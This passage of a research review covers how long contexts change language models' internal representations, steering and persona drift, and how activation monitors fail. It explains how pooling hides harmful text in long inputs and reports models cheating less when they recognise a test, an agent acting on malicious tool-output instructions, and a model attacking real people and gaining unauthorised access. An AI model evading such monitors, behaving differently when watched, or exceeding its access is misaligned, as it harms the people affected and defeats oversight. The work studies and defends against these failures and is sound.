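The third possibility is that the direction stood for "the speaker sincerely holds this" all along, rather than for factuality. On opposite day, the speaker knows the truth and says the reverse, so the inversion need not affect the direction, as the training required. In the chakra conversation, the speaker comes to hold false views about chakras but not about sound in a vacuum. A science fiction author doesn't sincerely hold the story's claims. This label would fit the main results without the direction changing its meaning, much as the Othello direction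 stayed the same under the label "mine" but seemed to flip under the label "black".

Evidence from other models makes role-play a less complete explanation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They then applied a probe for true and false statements to false claims the character would have accepted, such as that the aether transmits light, and to false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

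The model took on the character's identity in every test. For all 15 characters, the probe's scores shifted in favour of the claims the character would have accepted, but the shift was small, and those claims still scored much like other falsehoods. The probe could detect larger changes. In models made broadly misaligned by training on harmful medical advice, the scores of falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 28% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones.

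The two studies used different models, probes and claims, any of which might explain the disagreement. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations at the end of a statement in the user's message, but got similar results when the statement was in the model's own message. What the model had already said is a more promising explanation. Their characters came from a description or a list of biographical facts, whereas the chakra script had the assistant making claims about chakras for several turns. If this is the reason, the reversal depends more on the assistant having already made such claims than on the role itself. Running both probes on both kinds of prompt would help settle this.

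Information about the truth may also survive at tokens that a particular probe doesn't read. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested a truth probe on personas that deny facts. The probe scored 0.63, not far above chance, at the last token of the statement, but 0.90 at the token that ends the turn. Adding questions that the model had to answer with the opposite of the truth made the best probe even more robust. Lampinen and colleagues tried much the same remedy and still saw the reversal, but they read only the answer token, so their experiment can't show whether Gemma still represented the usual answers elsewhere.

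They acknowledge other limits. They tested few conversations and few concepts, because each conversation needs its own questions. Asking a question may also change the role the model is playing. And because they measured factuality after the answer, they couldn't easily test whether those representations cause anything. They also haven't established a mechanism. One way to look for it would be to block attention from the question and answer to the assistant's earlier claims, then check whether the margin recovers.

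### Steering at different points

To test for causal effects, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a second direction at the token just before the answer. Without a prior conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes", as intended. It had the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but made the model more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. So a steering vector that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

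A much more regular picture comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, while steering it towards or away from the same persona. They then measured the probability $p$ that its next answer would fit too. Their formula is

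$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $b$ reflects how likely the persona is at the outset, $a$ and $\gamma$ set the effects of steering and examples, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the model's prior belief in the persona, and the examples supply evidence for it.

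Take $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the persona becomes the more likely one after 16 examples, because $\sqrt{16}=4$. If steering adds 1, the crossover comes after 9. The same push has very different effects on the probability along the way:

| Examples | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% |
| 64 | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The same steering vector can therefore seem to have a strong effect at one point in a conversation and none at another. Across five personas, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit the formula.

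But the formula treats $a$ as a constant, so context can shrink the effect but not reverse it, and the formula doesn't cover the chakra result. The two findings needn't conflict. Bigelow and colleagues always used examples and vectors for the same persona, and all their examples pointed the same way, whereas in the chakra conversation the vector came from general facts and the context concerned something else. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages rather than individual prompts, and their formula breaks down when steering is too strong.

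A steering vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect even without earlier context. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction detects the concept well but steers the model away from it. This can't fully explain the chakra result, because that vector worked as intended before the conversation.

A steering vector may also promote something narrower than its name suggests. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse to match. Part of it stayed with the same literal label, as if the vector promoted a word more than the idea of a correct answer.

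Steering can stay effective through a long text. In *VERS* (2026), steering a reasoning model away from expressing doubt removed 99–100% of the doubt markers at every stage of its answers, up to the 50th paragraph. The model worked on one problem in one role throughout, so length alone doesn't seem to make steering unreliable.

### New structure beside the old

Context can also create a new arrangement of concepts without erasing the one from training. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a sequence of words made by moving repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour. The prompt did not include the grid, but after enough steps the model mostly predicted neighbours of the current word.

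Its activations changed as well. Park and colleagues averaged the residual vectors for each word over the latest 50 tokens and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot gradually came to look like the grid. To measure this, they used Dirichlet energy, which is low when linked words have similar vectors:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 .$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. For example, if three words in a row have the values 0, 5 and 1, using single numbers in place of vectors, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41, counting each link once. If the values become 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 2. In the experiments, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly.

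Some models already arrange the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues put the days on a new ring in scrambled order. The original circle remained in the two directions of greatest variation, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. A probe fitted to the original circle would have found it intact and missed the new ring, even though the model had learned to follow the new order in its predictions.

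Similarly, the usual answers in the chakra conversation could survive in directions that the classifier doesn't use. A new classifier, trained on topic questions after the conversation, might detect them. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fit a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion, and found that the direction shifted systematically as the discussion went on. Some of the difference between neighbouring turns may be noise, since some turns had as few as five examples of agreement or disagreement. A single correction for context is also unlikely to work for every concept because, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), context moves each concept in its own direction and by its own amount.

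Researchers disagree about what the grid result means. Park and colleagues suggest that the model searches for the structure behind the sequence, and they show that remembering a neighbour after one or two sightings doesn't reproduce the model's accuracy curve. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes a reply by Arditi (2026), who found induction heads in the same model and argued that they explain the improvement by accumulating information about which words follow which. The heads wouldn't need to represent the whole grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) adds that even when the activations clearly represent the grid, that doesn't mean the model can readily use the representation for something else.

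### Sparse autoencoders and change over time

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, find those features without anyone choosing a concept in advance. They learn a large dictionary $D$ of directions by minimising

$$\sum_t \Big( \lVert x_t - D z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \Big),$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at position $t$, $z_t$ lists how strongly each direction is active there, $R$ penalises using many of them, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

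The sum treats every position separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumes the features at one position are independent of those at the next, and that the number needed stays about the same throughout a text. Neither assumption fits language well. In the two models the paper examines, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in the current activation, and activations at later positions varied along more independent directions. If a late token needs 80 features, an autoencoder limited to 50 per token must leave some out or merge them.

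Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier activations and a part that is new. On Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations about as accurately as the best standard autoencoders. In 50 stories written for the test, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events, while the standard features mostly tracked individual words. In chats, the predictable part separated the user's text from the assistant's and changed smoothly over time.

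The smoothness comes partly from the method itself, which computes the predictable part as a mixture of earlier positions. The match with events is better evidence, as is a test on Park and colleagues' grid task. Replacing the predictable part with that of another word shifted the model's predictions to that word's neighbours for four of nine words, while the same replacement with standard features never worked. The method still assumes that the new part is independent over time, and it worked poorly in a late layer of Llama.

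The problem in the chakra conversation was that an autoencoder could miss slow changes. A feature changing its meaning is a separate problem, and either could occur without the other. Lampinen and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on fixed labels for such features too. Their concern is reasonable, but neither paper follows an individual feature through a conversation to see whether its label stops fitting.

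### Drift from the assistant persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead assume that one direction has a fixed meaning, and they interpret movement along it as a change in the model's persona. To find the direction, they had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The direction runs from the mean of these role averages to the average activation for the model's ordinary assistant replies.

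Steering the models along the axis supports its label. Steering away from the assistant end made all three more likely to take on another identity. Qwen 3 32B often generated a human life history for itself, Llama 3.3 70B produced human and nonhuman characters equally often, and Gemma 2 27B tended to produce nonhuman ones. Stronger steering sometimes produced mystical prose. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training. But these tests used short prompts, so they don't establish that the axis means the same thing late in a conversation.

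The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but all three drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message, so the drift didn't behave like steady accumulation. A numerical summary of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Part of this dependence could reflect stable differences between domains, since a message about code looks different from one about grief. But the conclusion fits the rapid swings in Gemma's factuality scores during the argument.

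When the first turn set up a role and the second made a harmful request, distance from the assistant end in the first turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful replies. The role itself also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful replies than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant end.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis:

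$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $h$ is the residual vector, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum. If $\tau$ is 5 and the current position is 2, the formula adds 3 along the axis. If the position is 7, it changes nothing. Applied in several layers at once, this reduced harmful replies to persona-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The researchers picked the layers and the minimum using these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

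Philosophical conversations about AI are also where Lampinen and colleagues saw factuality scores reverse, but no published study appears to have measured both effects in the same conversation. Holding Gemma near the assistant end during the chakra script would directly test the role-play explanation. If the factuality margin stayed positive, the reversal would probably be part of the change in persona. If it still became negative, the claims already in the text would be the more likely cause.

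## What does this mean for auditing a model used with long contexts?

Audit results from short prompts may not hold when people use the model with longer contexts. A test prompt may be a page long, while in use the model may answer after hours of conversation or with a million tokens of code in its input. A single digit in a question can switch which fact a head responds to, and a conversation can reverse a direction that separated true answers from false ones.

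Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment that appears only in some contexts separately from misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour. It rates the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment as low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes auditing before release from monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Nobody can test every long context in advance, so an audit has to cover the monitors as well as the model.

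### Changed representations and poor pooling

An activation monitor is a probe that runs while people use the model and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. It needs little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. The probe typically scores each token, and the monitor then pools these scores into one number for the whole input.

A monitor that scores each token and then pools the scores can fail on long inputs for two reasons. The representations may have changed, so that harmful tokens no longer score higher than harmless ones. Or the token scores may still be right, but the pooling hides them.

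To see how pooling can hide them, suppose 20 tokens of harmful text score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In an input of 100 tokens, the average is

$$\frac{20 \times 5 + 80 \times (-1)}{100} = +0.2 ,$$

and a threshold of 0 produces an alarm. In an input of 10,000 tokens, the same harmful text leaves the average at −0.99, almost the same as for an input with no harmful text at all.

Lowering the threshold for long inputs helps only up to a point, because the scores of harmless tokens vary. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average over $n$ tokens has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the harmful text raises the average by $120/n$. That rise is 12 standard deviations of the average at 100 tokens and 1.2 at 10,000, but only 0.13 at 900,000, which is too small for any threshold on the average to reliably separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

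Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but gives the monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the monitor splits the input into windows and raises an alarm if any window passes the threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 independent windows is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a rate of about 0.005% per window. This would take a higher threshold, so the monitor would miss more harmful text.

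Neighbouring passages in a document resemble each other, so its windows aren't really independent. The overall false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.1%, if harmless windows always set off the alarm together, to 100%, if no two ever did. An auditor therefore has to measure the rate on long inputs rather than calculate it from short ones.

The token scores show which problem a monitor has. Better pooling can help if the harmful tokens still score +5 in the long input, but not if they now score −1.

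### Probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and chose the alarm thresholds using short prompts. They tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which code from public repositories surrounded an ordinary or harmful request.

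One of the standard designs they tested was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

$$f = \sum_h \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}} .$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small neural network has processed it. For each of the probe's heads $h$, the learned vector $q_h$ determines the token's weight and $v_h$ determines its score. Learned weights delay dilution but don't prevent it. If each of the 20 harmful tokens gets 55 times the weight of a harmless one, together they have 93% of the total weight among 100 tokens but only 0.1% among 900,000.

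The team's new designs use maxima instead. MultiMax takes the highest token score for each head and adds these scores together. Another design computes the weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a long input doesn't dilute the effect of a harmful passage. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program, building on the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the two that the team selected also used maxima.

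| Classifier | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | False alarms, ordinary short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 1.1% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Final AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
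| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Both halves of the pooling problem appear here. Averages missed nearly everything on long prompts, while the false-alarm rate of the 20-head MultiMax probe rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82.1% on long ones. (Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long inputs, but these results show the opposite.)

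The ten-token design is the best evidence that pooling caused most of the problem. It was trained without long prompts, yet it caught 97% of the harmful long prompts with few false alarms. The activations must therefore have represented the harmful request in much the same way among a million tokens of code as in a short prompt. But the request was complete in itself, and the surrounding code didn't change its meaning. The experiment doesn't show that a probe would work in the harder case of a conversation that gradually changes the model's apparent role.

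Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Without this training, the probe missed seven out of eight harmful long prompts, a failure that would have been easy to overlook in a summary. Kramár and colleagues combine all their tests into one weighted error, and the original attention probe scored 3.5%, slightly better than a smaller language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at 3.7%.

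The team then combined a probe with a language model in a cascade, which uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and sends all other inputs to the language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of inputs gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. However, if pooling dilutes the signal from a harmful prompt so much that its score counts as clearly safe, the prompt never reaches the language model and the cascade can't correct the mistake.

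The ten-token probe still missed 26% of harmful multi-turn conversations, even though its training data included some, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. None of the methods reliably withstood deliberate attempts to evade them. The study covers only input monitoring, so it doesn't show whether a probe could flag a response partway through. Google has nevertheless used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

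### When the whole conversation matters

Taking the maximum over tokens suits a request that fits in a few sentences, but some concepts are spread over more text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B to find conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical ones. The best probes used a plain or weighted average over all tokens. Probes that took the maximum did worse overall, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

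No single pooling rule is safe for every monitor. A probe that detects high-stakes situations needs evidence from the whole text, but averaging over the whole text dilutes the signal from a short harmful request. An auditor could run whole-text averaging alongside a pooling rule that is sensitive to short passages, but would have to count their combined false alarms.

At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such probes are better as a first filter than as the sole basis for intervening. Their probes also improved after training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where they would be used, which is encouraging for auditors, who may be able to label only a few real conversations.

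### From a good score to a usable alarm

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. Suppose that, out of 100 safe cases, six score above all 10 unsafe ones and the other 94 score below them all. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that allows at most five false alarms misses every unsafe case.

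Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether probes could predict when an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would act on a malicious instruction in a tool's output. Gao grouped ten attempts at the same task into one case because a real system might retry a task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but with the threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

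Grouping matters because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts, just as it does with the number of text windows. If each of $n$ independent attempts has a false-alarm rate $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm in the whole case is $1-(1-p)^n$. A rate of 5% per attempt becomes 40% over ten attempts and 64% over twenty. A monitor may check an agent that works for hours far more than twenty times.

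Two monitors also raised more false alarms on the test cases than intended. Their thresholds had been set on other data to give a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the rates on the test cases were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that there would have been only a 0.2% chance of a rate of at least 18.7% if both sets of cases had come from the same distribution. The test cases probably differed in some way from those used to set the thresholds, though not necessarily in length.

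Setting a threshold for rare false alarms takes many safe examples. The strictest choice is to put the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent safe cases. If the true false-alarm rate there is still above $\alpha$, all $m$ cases must have missed the top $\alpha$ of the distribution, which has a probability of $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)} .$$

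Certifying a threshold with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) requires at least 29 independent safe cases for a false-alarm rate of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 such cases and so couldn't certify any threshold even at 10%.

These results don't show that activation monitors generally fail. The tool-output test used one small agent and had two fewer unsafe cases than Gao planned, and its results depend on the choice of ten attempts per case. On high-stakes inputs, adding activations to a monitor based on word patterns raised detection from 38% to 64%, with the thresholds for both versions set to allow at most 5% false alarms.

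### Behaviour that changes as context accumulates

The model's behaviour can also change over a long interaction. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task that filled their context, and asked again. They also had the models choose actions that implied a position, such as using a particular tool, and had another language model judge which position each action reflected.

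In some tasks, another model debated the tested model or tried to persuade it for up to ten rounds, on moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests. In others, the tested model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them online, and then answered political questions. The table shows how often stated positions and actions changed, in that order.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
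|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7%, 40.6% | 72.7%, 43.3% | 13.5%, 10.1% | 1.7%, 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9%, 40.0% | 27.2%, 37.8% | 18.4%, 17.8% | 10.6%, 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4%, 23.9% | 37.8%, 25.0% | 12.2%, 9.1% | 10.1%, 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4%, 17.8% | 24.4%, 19.4% | 6.7%, 15.6% | 5.3%, 10.8% |

Asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute for observing what it does. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions much more often than its stated positions, and GPT-5 did the reverse. In the two models that Geng and colleagues followed over different numbers of rounds, stated positions mostly changed early in the persuasion, while actions continued to change. A short test could therefore miss much of the change in actions, even if it caught most of the change in stated positions.

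These are raw rates of change, and a model might sometimes give a different answer if asked the same question twice. For GPT-5's political opinions this can't explain much, since only 1.7% changed after research. It could matter more for the safety requests, which the researchers chose because one model accepted them and another refused. Small influences may be enough to change a model's answer in such borderline cases. The questions for debate and reading also differed, so the gap between the results doesn't show that arguing changes a model more than reading does. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

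How much a model relies on its context also depends on its training. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. Models trained with documents from the question's own subject did better than models trained with unrelated documents when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or there were no documents. An audit without context would have detected only part of this difference.

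### Models that recognise a test

Developers often have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on the institute's tests of unreleased models and reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Audits face a related problem called evaluation awareness, in which a model distinguishes tests from real use and adapts its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that auditors therefore need access to models' internals.

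Awareness of being evaluated doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations from real use. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective and telling it a wrong one shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions.

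A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task on which the model sometimes cheated and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs. In the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line also hinted at what the test was measuring, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding about objectives. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

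Measuring whether a model is aware of being tested is easier than measuring how that awareness affects its behavior. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 says that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure doesn't show whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. The figure is also valid only if the readouts keep the same meaning throughout a transcript.

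### What an audit can do

The most direct way to test a model in long contexts is to replay real histories. An auditor takes saved conversations and agent logs, with personal details removed, cuts each one off at several points, and lets the model continue from each point. Real histories should contain fewer signs that the model is being tested than invented ones.

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had no part in an evaluation. UK AISI later re-created the evaluation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). As in the original incident, the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Re-creating the situation revealed behaviour that direct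 questions alone would not have shown. This evidence comes from one kind of incident, and how well replays predict behaviour across ordinary long conversations remains untested.

Choosing which histories to examine is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that contained a fourth incident. A wider search flagged 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A filter like this finds only the kind of problem it is designed to detect, so an audit should also replay some histories chosen at random.

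By Gao's formula, an auditor who finds no failure in 299 independent replays can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for histories like those sampled. Ten stopping points in one conversation don't count as ten independent replays.

A replay alone doesn't show which part of the history caused a failure. To investigate that, an auditor can give the model the same final request after the real history, after unrelated text of the same length, and with nothing before it. If the failure rates were 12%, 3% and 2%, the content of the history would matter much more than its length. Repeating each condition would show how much the answers vary by chance. The same design could test whether examples of one narrow fault, such as careless code, lead to faults in unrelated tasks.

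Experiments support parts of this approach. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared supporting, conflicting and absent documents, and studies of entity binding used filler to separate the length of a text from the number of names in it. Using all these controls on long real conversations would extend that work.

Recalibrating a monitor by length means setting a separate threshold for each range of input lengths, using safe inputs from that range. The jump in MultiMax's false alarms on long prompts suggests that this would help, but it isn't a test of such thresholds. Higher thresholds would reduce those false alarms but also cause the monitor to miss some harmful prompts, and the results above don't show how many. Certifying a 1% false-alarm rate in five length ranges would also require at least 1,495 independent safe inputs, many of them very long. For a monitor that averages over all tokens, changing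 the pooling is the better remedy.

An auditor can recheck features by inserting statements with known labels late in replayed conversations and scoring them with the original probe. Some statements should concern the conversation's topic, because factuality scores reversed on that topic while staying roughly the same on general questions. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments show that this kind of check can detect a reversal. It is less certain that retraining the probe can correct for one, because the gain from 32 new examples came from adapting probes to new datasets, not to later points in a conversation.

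Steering vectors need the same check, since one that works at the start of a conversation can have the opposite effect later. If an audit relies on a head or circuit, the auditor should also repeat the ablation or patching in the long context, because circuits found on one template can fail on another. This last recommendation is extrapolated from tests on short prompts.
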